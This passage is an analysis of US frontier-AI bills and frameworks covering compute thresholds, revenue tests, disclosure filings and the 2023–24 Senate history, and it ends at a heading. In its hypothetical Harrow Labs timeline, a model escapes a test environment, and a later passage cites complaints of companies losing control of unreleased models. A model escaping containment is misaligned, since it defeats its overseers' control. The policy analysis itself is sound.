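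The table compares the tests. Its wording comes from Senator Blumenthal's office for the 2023 framework, AGORA for the April 2024 framework, Congress Docket for S. 5616, the U.S. Senate text for S. 2938, and LegiScan for the FRONTIER Act.

| Text | Training compute | Kind of model | Size of company | Who could change the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | No figure | "Sophisticated general-purpose" models, or models used in high-risk situations | Any | Not stated |
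| Romney group's framework, April 2024 | More than 10^26 | General-purpose, or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development | Any | Regular re-evaluation, by nobody in particular |
| S. 5616, December 2024 | More than 10^26 | General-purpose, or designed for outputs on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities; also accessible to users in the US | Any | Congress, with advice from the Secretary of Commerce at least every two years |
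| S. 2938, 2025 | More than 10^26 | Any AI system | Any | Secretary of Energy proposes, Congress approves |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | More than 10^26, including later fine-tuning | General-purpose | Any, for reports on models and incidents. To register: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. For an outside assessor: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only; otherwise Congress |

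### Specialised models

The third column matters most for single-purpose models. Suppose a company uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a model only on DNA and protein sequences. S. 5616 would cover the model because the bill names biology, and S. 2938 would cover it because that bill applies regardless of a model's purpose. The FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't, because it applies only to models with a broad data set, general outputs and a wide range of possible tasks. A company could therefore build a very large pathogen-design tool without becoming a frontier developer under that act.

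This gap is hypothetical for now. Epoch AI searched for large models in mid-2025 and found no publicly disclosed biology model trained with more than even 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore have covered no known biology models, which may be why Biden's order set a much lower one for them.

S. 5616 covers only a model that "is accessible to users in the United States", but its main duties apply before release, when no user has access. Although the bill says "is" rather than "will be", a court would probably read the phrase to include models that a developer is about to offer to Americans.

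### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers can estimate the compute for an ordinary language model from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameter then takes about four more.

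Take a model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) and 2 × 10^13 tokens (20 trillion) of training text:

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26

This model passes the threshold by 20 per cent. A second model has 4 × 10^11 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens:

6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 3.6 × 10^25

The second model uses just over a third of the threshold compute, so none of the four texts that set a numerical threshold would cover it. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is about the same size, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The second model's developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold without making the model larger.

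The formula assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token, but many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters at a time. If the trillion-parameter model used one-eighth of its parameters for each token, its training would take 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and no bill would cover it. A model's advertised parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether a bill would cover it.

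Later training can also push a model over the threshold. A developer might use 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good answers to practice tasks. The FRONTIER Act expressly adds the two, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. S. 5616 refers to the "total quantity" of compute, which suggests the same sum, while S. 2938 doesn't address the point.

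Adding the runs together creates a difficulty for small firms. A start-up might download the first model above and fine-tune it for hospitals using very little compute. S. 5616 would clearly treat the start-up as a developer, because its definition includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the hospital model would count as a frontier model, since the total includes the original run. It is less clear that the start-up would have "trained" it, since someone else did nearly all the work. Even if it had, it would have to file only the reports required of developers of every size.

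### The data-centre test in S. 5616

S. 5616 would also have required owners to report data centres with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, the speed the Commerce Department had used in its 2024 proposal. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 11.6 days.

Data centres don't sustain their theoretical maximum speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40 per cent utilisation, the same run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. GPT-4's training run shows that 40 per cent is realistic. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At full speed for 95 days, those chips would have performed about 6.4 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is a third of that, which implies utilisation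 of about 33 per cent.

Reaching 10^20 operations a second takes about 100,000 of NVIDIA's later H100 chips at the 16-bit precision common in training. The same chips run about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so 50,000 might be enough. The bill doesn't specify a precision, so an owner with 70,000 chips could have argued that they were above or below the threshold.

The biggest sites have since grown well beyond the reporting level. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. That is about 15 times the reporting level. At 40 per cent utilisation, the site could finish a run of 10^26 operations in under two days.

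A site at half the reporting threshold could also train a covered model, though the run would take about 58 days. The bill counts only machines in the same physical place, so a company could also have linked two sites that were each below the threshold. But training across several sites is less efficient, and few companies would accept that just to avoid reporting an address.

### A rich laboratory with no revenue

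The FRONTIER Act is the only one of these texts whose coverage also depends on a company's finances. Alder Labs, a hypothetical company, has raised $8 billion from investors and spent $3 billion on AI over the past three years. It trained the 1.2 × 10^26 model above, uses it only for its own research, and has never sold anything.

Alder is a frontier developer because it has trained a model above the compute threshold. Its spending is three times what the "large" test requires, but the test also requires more than $50 million in gross revenue over the same 36 months, and Alder has none. It therefore isn't a large frontier developer and wouldn't have to register, even though it may own one of the most capable models in the country. It would still have to report critical safety incidents. S. 2938 has no revenue test and would require Alder to take part in federal testing.

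The bill might still cover Alder, because it doesn't define "gross revenues". Money from investors isn't normally revenue, but interest on that money might be. At 4 per cent interest, the $5 billion Alder hasn't spent would earn $200 million in a year. Alder's lawyers would presumably argue that revenue means sales.

Alder would have to register soon after it began selling a product. The bill applies the test on the first day of each month. If Alder began earning $10 million a month in January 2029, it would have earned exactly $50 million by 1 June, which isn't "in excess of" the limit. It would qualify on 1 July and have until 29 September to file. The gap mainly benefits laboratories that plan to develop very advanced AI before selling anything, and the government might particularly want to know about these companies.

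Changing "both" to "either" would close the gap, but it would also require any frontier developer with modest sales to register. Dropping the revenue test only for registration would be simpler, and a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford the cost of filing a form.

A company with plenty of revenue could also avoid coverage by training cheaply. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours of H100 chip time. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million. A profitable manufacturer could pay for that, spend a few hundred million more on failed experiments, and remain well below $1 billion.

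The spending test covers development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, but doesn't mention the cost of running a finished model for customers. A developer that used the same chips for both purposes would have to divide their cost, and a developer close to the limit would have a reason to assign more of it to running the model for customers. But it couldn't delay the cost by spreading it over several years in its accounts, because the bill counts money when a company pays or owes it.

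The bill also counts the revenue and spending of affiliates, which is meant to stop a large technology company from avoiding the test by putting its AI work in a subsidiary. But it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary" and doesn't mention direct control. Under a literal reading, a parent company that owned a laboratory through a holding company would count as an affiliate, while one that owned it outright would not. A court might well read direct ownership into the definition, but adding the words "directly or" would settle the matter.

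California uses the same compute threshold but classes a frontier developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Alder would not count as large under that test either. A laboratory that earned $20 million a year and spent $1 billion over three years would be large under the federal bill but not in California.

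### How many models exceed 10^26?

S. 5616 might have covered no models when the Romney group introduced it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, a February 2025 paper, says that no known model had crossed the 10^26 threshold. The first to do so in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released the same month. By April, two publicly available models exceeded the threshold, according to the estimates used in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025).

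Based on Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, the threshold would have covered some leading companies' models but not others. Grok-3 was far above it, at 4.6 × 10^26. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had a "speculative" estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, but the true figure might have been as low as 5 × 10^25. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was below the threshold, at 6.4 × 10^25. Transformer reported that its successor, GPT-5, used less compute in pre-training, the long first stage of training on text. A company could therefore release a better model that was further below the threshold, at least before compute from later training was counted.

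These are outsiders' estimates, and Epoch AI had no figure for several important models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI often estimates a model's compute from its test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would be enough to put GPT-4.5 over the threshold. Officials would have the same trouble identifying a developer that didn't come forward, although the developer would know how much compute it had used.

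The largest runs have grown since then. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests 1.3 × 10^27 for a more recent model, "probably Mythos 5", but this is a commentator's guess, not a figure from Anthropic. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's 2026 figures. At that rate, a developer whose largest run was 3.6 × 10^25 would reach the threshold in about eight months.

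In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its projections for 2027 ranged from about 10 in a more cautious scenario to about 80 in the most aggressive one. Kumar and Manning forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Both forecasts rely on past trends in spending and model sizes, so they could be badly wrong if companies keep finding ways to improve their models with less training compute.

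The forecasts also don't count the companies that would have to file. They include foreign models, some of which might never be available in the United States, and Epoch AI leaves out versions that developers make by further training an existing model. The FRONTIER Act's register of companies would grow more slowly than the number of models. S. 5616 would have required an evaluation for each model before release, so its office could have gone from almost nothing to review to dozens of notices a year.

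### Raising and lowering the threshold

If the number of large models keeps growing, officials may want to raise the compute threshold to focus on the most advanced ones. But developers keep learning to get the same abilities from less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

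Training the first model above took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If efficiency improved threefold, a developer could train an equally capable model a year later with 4 × 10^25 operations. If it improved 60-fold, 2 × 10^24 would be enough. Neither of these later models would count as a frontier model.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold or the revenue and spending tests by regulation, but not lower any of them. The Under Secretary would review the figures at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising them or leaving them unchanged. An increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule.

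This one-way power fits badly with the bill's instruction that the Under Secretary set each threshold to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Such advances would usually justify a lower threshold. An Under Secretary who concluded that models at 4 × 10^25 had become dangerous could publish that finding but would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover them.

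The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions that officials can raise the thresholds but doesn't explain why they can't lower them. This restriction protects smaller companies from an agency that might gradually extend its reach, but it also means the law would cover less and less of what matters if efficiency improved quickly.

S. 2938 would allow a change in either direction. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, perhaps one based on what a model can do, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. S. 5616 would have had the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes based on models' ability to pose the listed weapons and cyber risks. Similarly, from 2027 a California state department must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions in the state's law, Inside Global Tech reports.

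A relative threshold would rise with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, and forecast that it would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would make an agency's workload easier to predict. But if the largest run really has reached 1.3 × 10^27, the threshold would now be 1.3 × 10^26, and the model at 1.2 × 10^26 would no longer be covered, even though its ability to help with a weapon would not have changed.

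### Computing after training

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute for each question. The model might reason for longer, or produce a hundred answers and pick the best. Engineers call this inference-time computing, and it does not add to the total compute used in training.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates how large the effect could be. A capability that needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 if the model can reason at length or try repeatedly. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but if they are even roughly right, a developer could use a hundredth of the threshold training compute and still offer the capabilities that worried the bills' sponsors, though each answer would take more computation.

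The FRONTIER Act would count the computing power companies use to teach models to reason through reinforcement learning, but not the computing power a finished model uses to reason for its users. S. 2938 defines computing power more broadly, to include the resources used to "deploy, and run" models. But its threshold is based on the computing power used in training, so the broader definition probably changes nothing.

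Developers can also save training compute through distillation, in which they train a small model on a large model's answers and it gains many of the same abilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation and the reuse of existing models could keep developers below regulatory thresholds entirely. The FRONTIER Act adds up the work a developer does on "a preceding foundation model", but a distilled model can be a new model with its own short training run. The bill doesn't clearly require the distilled model's developer to include the compute used to train the original.

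Ansari still thinks training thresholds are useful as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look. The FRONTIER Act makes the threshold a condition of coverage, so even the Secretary's emergency orders couldn't apply to a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is more flexible because it would let the Secretary of Commerce designate models by their capabilities.

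## What developers would have had to disclose, and to whom

S. 5616, S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act all use training compute to determine which models they cover, but none expressly requires developers to report how much compute they used. S. 2938 comes closest, because the Secretary of Energy could ask for details of the training. Under the other two bills, developers would decide for themselves whether they had passed the threshold, and officials would not routinely receive a compute figure to check.

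The table compares the filings field by field. "On request" means a developer must provide the item only if officials ask for it, and a dash means the text states no duty. The entries come from copies of the two frameworks from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal and AGORA, the texts of S. 5616 and S. 2938 on Congress.gov, and the copy of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

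| Information | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Romney group's framework | S. 5616 | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | Company registers; no date; owners not mentioned | — | — | — | Large developers: yearly, and when details change |
| Existence of a training run | — | Before the run | — | On request | — |
| Compute used | — | Hardware sellers and cloud providers report large purchases or use | — | On request | — |
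| Training data | Essential facts, to users and business customers; no date | — | Types of data, in the evaluation before release | The data itself, on request | — |
| Model weights and code | — | — | Possibly, on request during a review | Both, on request | No copy sent routinely; outside reviewers get access |
| Test results | Accuracy and safety, to users and business customers; no date | At the evaluation before release | Before release | On request; the government also runs its own tests | By release, on the developer's website |
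| Safeguards | Programmes required for a licence | Possible reports during development | Report on red-teaming; date left to regulations | On request | Large developers: published frontier AI framework |
| Security measures | — | Possible reports during development | Report on cybersecurity; date left to regulations | On request | Large developers: in the same framework |
| Incidents | Reporting programme and public database; no deadline | — | — | On request | Within 72 hours |
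| Internal use | — | — | — | On request | Large developers: every three months |
| Data-centre location | — | — | Owner and location; date left to regulations | — | Company offices only |

### Findings, precautions and addresses under S. 5616

Under S. 5616, a developer's main filing would have been its own evaluation of the model, sent to the Commerce Department with its notice before release. Besides measuring weapons risks, the evaluation had to be usable for assessing "the types of data on which the model is trained and model weights". A developer might therefore have told officials that its model had learned from virology papers without sending them the papers. The bill doesn't define what an assessment of weights would involve. The developer would have run the test itself, so the weights could have stayed on its computers.

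Developers would also have reported on how they were following the standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity. The red-teaming standards could have covered the selection and processing of training data, so a report might have described how a company removed instructions for making nerve agents from its data. The office could have set up ways to verify what developers reported about cybersecurity, possibly through inspections or only through requests for more documents.

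The much shorter data-centre report required only the owner's name and the location, not the number of chips at the site or who was renting them. Officials could request additional materials only from someone seeking to release a model, and only those needed for a review. The bill didn't list these materials, so a developer couldn't have known in advance whether officials would ask for a few missing test scores or the model's weights.

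### The list in S. 2938

Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could request a model's underlying code, training data, weights, "interface engine or other implementation", and detailed information about its training and architecture. ("Interface engine" may be a slip for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model.) The list isn't exhaustive, because under the bill requests "may include" these items.

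These files would be very large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If it was trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, the text takes up another 80 terabytes. Investigators could search the full text for mentions of particular pathogens, which they couldn't do with a summary. They would also receive any personal information and copyrighted books the developer had collected, and would see which data the developer had chosen, which many companies regard as one of their most valuable secrets.

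### Company, model and internal-use reports under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act splits the required information across several filings. A large developer registers by filing a disclosure statement, which gives every name it does business under, its principal place of business, each US office, and three contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 per cent or more.

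The statement would therefore omit a foreign fund that held 30 per cent of a public company but include one that held 5 per cent of a private company. The gap in disclosure is smaller than it looks, because investors with more than 5 per cent of a public company generally already have to report their stakes to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

By the time it released a model, any frontier developer would have to publish a report on it. The report would have to give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and restrictions, and a way for people to contact the company. It would also have to describe the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. It would not have to mention training data, compute or the number of parameters.

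Smaller frontier developers could also leave out much of the safety information. The bill requires results only from assessments that a company conducted under its frontier AI framework, and only large developers must write such a framework. A smaller developer without one could publish a report that covers languages and intended uses but includes no test results.

In a third filing, a large developer would summarize the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models. It would send this summary at least every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the Under Secretary. The bill doesn't specify what the summary must contain, so a developer might describe each model separately or cover all of them in a few paragraphs.

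### Who could read the filings

The 2023 framework was the most open of the five texts. It would have created a public database of models and incidents for consumers and researchers, and given independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate a model's performance. It didn't mention trade secrets or redactions. At the other extreme, neither S. 5616 nor S. 2938 requires any filing to be public. S. 5616 would have given Congress yearly statistics on reviews, and S. 2938 would give it an oversight plan that draws on test results.

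The FRONTIER Act sorts its filings more carefully:

| Filing | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | A list of the companies that have filed, without their contacts | The whole statement |
| Frontier AI framework | The document, with any redactions | An unredacted copy if the company redacted anything |
| Model report | The same | The same |
| Yearly compliance audit | A summary and a redacted report | Unclear |
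| Assessment by an IVO, for the largest developers | A summary and a redacted report | The full report |
| Incident reports | Nothing directly | The full report |
| Internal-use summaries | Nothing directly | The full summary |

It isn't clear whether the public list would name the companies' owners. The Under Secretary must publish "a list of large frontier developers" without their contact information. That exclusion suggests the list would contain more than company names, but the bill doesn't expressly require publishing anything else. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the list a "public registry" but doesn't clarify whether it would include owners.

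The rules on the audit report conflict. One clause entitles the Under Secretary to a redacted version, while another requires a company that redacts any publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The second clause would probably apply to the audit report too, since the company has to publish it, but the drafters could have made this clear by deleting "redacted" from the first.

Training data is the largest gap in what the public would learn. California already requires developers to post high-level summaries of their training data. According to ArcaMax, the June 2026 discussion draft would have overridden that law. The narrower July bill would override state rules on disclosing how a company trained a model only where the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk, so the California summaries would probably survive.

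Other senators wanted to give the Federal Trade Commission a larger role. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported that Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford were introducing a bipartisan bill under which the Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

### Redactions and trade secrets

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can redact its public reports to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity or the methods it uses to prevent risks. It can also redact them to protect public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of information it removed, justify the removal and keep the original for at least five years.

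The bill limits redactions more strictly in the largest developers' IVO assessments than in model reports. Redactions to the assessments must be "reasonably necessary", and a federal or participating state official who thinks one goes too far can have the Under Secretary review it within 30 days. The clause on model reports contains neither the limit nor the review. A company could redact an embarrassing test result as a trade secret. The Under Secretary would have the full text, but the bill provides no procedure for making the company restore the result. The Under Secretary could write standards for justifying redactions, which might discourage the worst cases.

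Confidential filings also need protection from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone can request federal records. The FRONTIER Act exempts the IVO assessments and their supporting materials, but not incident reports or internal-use summaries, even though it describes both as confidential. To withhold those, officials would have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets and confidential business information. These exemptions would cover much of the material, but a company might hesitate to write a frank report without knowing how a court would apply them.

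S. 5616 left the protection of trade secrets to procedures that the under secretary would have written within a year. S. 2938 has no clause on trade secrets. Developers would still have some protection under either bill, because a general federal law makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without authority. But S. 2938 provides for outside assessors, and the department would probably have to bind them to secrecy by contract.

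### If someone stole the filings

Secrecy rules don't protect disclosed information from hackers. S. 2938 creates the greatest risk of theft because the Energy Department could hold several companies' model weights in one place. A thief who now has to break into each developer separately could steal them all from one badly protected server and run the models without the developers' controls. Given the department's record of intrusions, this risk is serious unless it tests the models on the developers' own computers.

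Test results are less valuable than weights but still dangerous if stolen. If a red-team report records which prompts got a model to explain a nerve agent, anyone with the report and an account could reuse them. The developer could fix the fault if it learned of the theft, but not in copies of a model whose weights were public.

The FRONTIER Act does not require developers to routinely send model weights to the government. Auditors and IVOs work with the developer's own records and systems, and the developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict their note-taking. Officials can ask for access to the material supporting an IVO assessment, which might include weights, but they can be given access without receiving a copy.

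A company that redacts a passage because it would help attackers must send the full version to the Under Secretary, so the office would gradually collect the most sensitive parts of every company's reports. The bill requires the Under Secretary to take "all necessary precautions" with incident reports and internal-use summaries and to show them only to staff who need them, but it provides no dedicated funding for those precautions.

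State attorneys general can also opt in to receive the incident reports and internal-use summaries. The need-to-know rule binds the Under Secretary and doesn't mention the states, although federal regulations could require secure transmission. If 30 states opted in, the documents could be stolen from 30 more offices, some with much smaller security budgets than a federal department.

### One developer and one model under five texts

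Harrow Labs, a hypothetical private company in Ohio, has earned $300 million and spent $6 billion on AI over three years. It owns a data centre with 120,000 H100 chips, whose combined computing capacity at 16-bit precision is above the reporting level in S. 5616. On 4 March 2030 it starts training its first frontier model, using 2 × 10^26 operations. At 40 per cent utilisation the run takes 48 days and ends on 21 April.

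The table treats each text as if it were in force, with any necessary regulations in place. The two frameworks were never meant to work as statutes, so their columns are the most speculative.

| Date | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Romney group's framework | S. 5616 | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2029: data centre opens | — | Chip seller reports the purchase | Harrow reports owner and location; date set by regulation | — | — |
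| 7 January 2030: work on the model begins | May have to register | Harrow gives notice | — | — | — |
| 4 March: training starts | — | Harrow gives notice beforehand | May have to report on precautions | Harrow must take part and answer requests | — |
| 2 May: staff start using the model | — | — | — | Requests possible | — |
| 14 May: the model escapes a test environment | Incident report; no deadline | — | — | Requests possible | Incident report by 17 May |
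| 30 June | — | — | — | Requests possible | Disclosure statement; frontier AI framework; first internal-use summary due about now |
| 2 September: release | Licence, with information about the model | Evaluation and licence beforehand | Findings and notice beforehand | All requests answered beforehand | Model report on Harrow's website |
| After release | Entry in the public database | — | Further reports on precautions, if required | Requests possible | Summaries every three months; yearly audit and renewal |

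Harrow's registration deadline is 30 June because of the FRONTIER Act's monthly test of a company's size. Harrow passes 10^26 operations on 28 March, halfway through the training run, qualifies as a large frontier developer on 1 April, and has 90 days from then to register. By the deadline, the model has been finished for ten weeks, but the disclosure statement doesn't have to mention it.

The Commerce Department would therefore first learn of the model from Harrow's report of the 14 May escape. The report would have to give the date, explain why the escape counted as a critical safety incident, and state whether it involved internal use. Without such an incident, officials might not have heard about the model until the internal-use summary at the end of June. They would have known about it in January under the Romney group's framework.

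S. 5616 would have given officials fuller test results than most of the other proposals would have, but it wouldn't have required a report of the escape. Harrow might have mentioned the escape in its findings if the model had used hacking skills to get out. Otherwise the findings could have been complete without it, because the evaluation covered only weapons and cyber risks.

Under S. 2938, the department might ask the same company, Harrow, for its model weights in May and its training data in June, or it might never learn that the company existed.

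### Before training, and models that stay inside the company

Only the Romney group's framework clearly required every covered developer to give notice before training, and the senators dropped that duty when they wrote S. 5616. The 2023 framework might also have required notice before training, if planning a model counted as "developing" one. S. 2938 counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, so the Secretary could ask for its plans before the run began, but would first have to learn of the run from someone else.

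The FRONTIER Act's internal-use summaries are the only routine filing in the three bills that would clearly cover models a developer never releases. S. 5616 would have required an evaluation only from someone seeking to release a model.

In their September 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups complained that companies hadn't been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what those models could do. The FRONTIER Act would give officials some of that insight. The public would get much less, because the Under Secretary's yearly incident report, first due by 1 January 2028, would combine cases and omit company names. The report would go to Congress and the president, and the bill doesn't require its publication.

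That month senators were also discussing letting the Secretary of Commerce request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This power could apply to models before release, depending on how the senators wrote it.

A model that nobody uses could be missing from the routine filings under all three bills. Suppose Harrow finished training a model in April, decided it was too dangerous and locked the weights away before its staff had used it. Harrow would still have to register under the FRONTIER Act, but its registration statement wouldn't name the model, the summaries would cover only internal use, and there would be no release to report. The yearly audit might mention the model. Otherwise, Harrow wouldn't have to tell officials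 about it unless something went wrong, such as theft of the weights.

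## Why no bill passed in 2023 and 2024

In September 2023, Blumenthal hoped to pass a law on high-risk AI models by the end of the year, according to Quartz's *US lawmakers want regulations for high risk AI models* (2023). By the time the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, no committee had voted on licensing frontier developers, and the Romney group's bill to review models before release had been introduced only two weeks earlier. Meanwhile, the Senate had put much of its effort into private discussions and bills on research and voluntary standards.

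### The AI Insight Forums

In June 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, said ordinary committee hearings weren't enough to deal with AI. Between September and December, he held nine closed meetings with experts, called the AI Insight Forums. His co-hosts were Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans.

The first AI Insight Forum took place on 13 September 2023, the day after the hearing on the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. More than 65 senators came, but they couldn't ask questions and reporters couldn't watch, according to Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023). The guests included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. When Schumer asked whether government needed a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand. But some guests wanted a new agency, while others wanted to use existing bodies such as NIST. Schumer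 said afterwards that people had mentioned licensing and testing but "no consensus emerged yet", as quoted in Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023).

Hawley didn't attend. He told reporters outside that the key was to write legislation not "dictated by tech moguls", according to Communications Daily (2023), which also reported that the idea of licensing was gaining momentum.

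The eighth forum, on 6 December, was the most relevant to frontier models because it dealt with long-term and catastrophic risks. Schumer began by giving each of the 17 participants 30 seconds to estimate the probability of doom from very advanced AI. Stuart Russell, who had testified in July, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. The participants also discussed regulatory bodies and risk thresholds, but only two senators besides the hosts attended any of the session.

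Afterwards, in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) listed four points he thought everyone could agree on. They included a need to "create and enforce guardrails" and a federal role in research on keeping AI under control. He didn't mention licensing, registration or review before release. Rounds said it was now time for the committees "to actually step in".

### The May 2024 roadmap

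The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group heard from more than 150 experts before publishing their 31-page *AI Roadmap* on 15 May 2024. Their most expensive request was at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence. They didn't propose a licence, a register or a new regulator. Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024), lawyers at the firm Covington, wrote in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* that the roadmap did not "even contemplate a comprehensive AI law".

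The senators asked committees to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". In the meantime, they encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards. Companies could ignore this advice, and the industry would presumably write the standards. The senators preferred rules based on what a model can do, but committees could explore "proxy metrics" where tests couldn't measure that. These might have included training compute.

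The Romney group's April letter, addressed to these same four senators, had asked for notice before training and a licence before release. The roadmap doesn't mention the letter, but it does support funding for work on AI-enhanced chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also asks committees to consider when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. It leaves the letter's main question, whether developers should need permission to release a model, for committees to answer.

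Timing may have contributed to this. The Romney group was accepting comments until 17 May, two days after the roadmap came out, and had no bill for the working group to endorse. But having a bill didn't guarantee support. The roadmap endorsed several existing bills by number and didn't mention Thune and Klobuchar's S. 3312, which had been introduced six months earlier.

In September 2023, Thune expected Schumer to suggest something "heavy-handed", according to a 2023 summary by the law firm Akin Gump. But Thune's own bill, which made risk assessments compulsory, would have required more of companies than the roadmap did.

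### The July 2024 committee votes

The Senate Commerce Committee had planned to consider some AI bills in May 2024 but pulled them from the agenda, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). The committee's *Executive Session* (2024) page shows that it approved ten AI bills on 31 July, nine by voice vote and the CREATE AI Act by 19 votes to 7.

Most of the ten bills would have had the government fund, teach or advise people. The CREATE AI Act would have set up a national research resource for AI, and others dealt with education and training for small businesses. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have established NIST's AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, in law and had it write voluntary guidelines. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed that bill in the week of the vote, according to Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances*. S. 3312,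 by contrast, would have required companies using AI for certain sensitive purposes to assess the risks. The committee couldn't vote on licensing frontier developers, because neither Blumenthal and Hawley nor the Romney group had introduced a bill.

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected even to the milder bills. He complained that "wealthy and well-connected AI entrepreneurs" were exaggerating the dangers of their own products and asking the government to save them from themselves, and he wanted AI legislation to be "incremental and targeted". The committee accepted several of his amendments to the Future of AI Innovation Act, but he still said he would oppose the bills on the Senate floor unless their sponsors changed them, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter August 2 2024* (2024).

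The Senate was about to leave for its August recess in an election year. The law firm Mintz, in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), thought the bills were unlikely to pass and guessed that Schumer hoped to attach AI provisions to must-pass year-end legislation. The committee didn't formally send the CREATE AI Act to the full Senate until 17 December, according to Congress Docket's *CREATE AI Act of 2024* (2024). The Future of AI Innovation Act and S. 3312 followed a day later. None of the three received a floor vote.

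### The House and its task force

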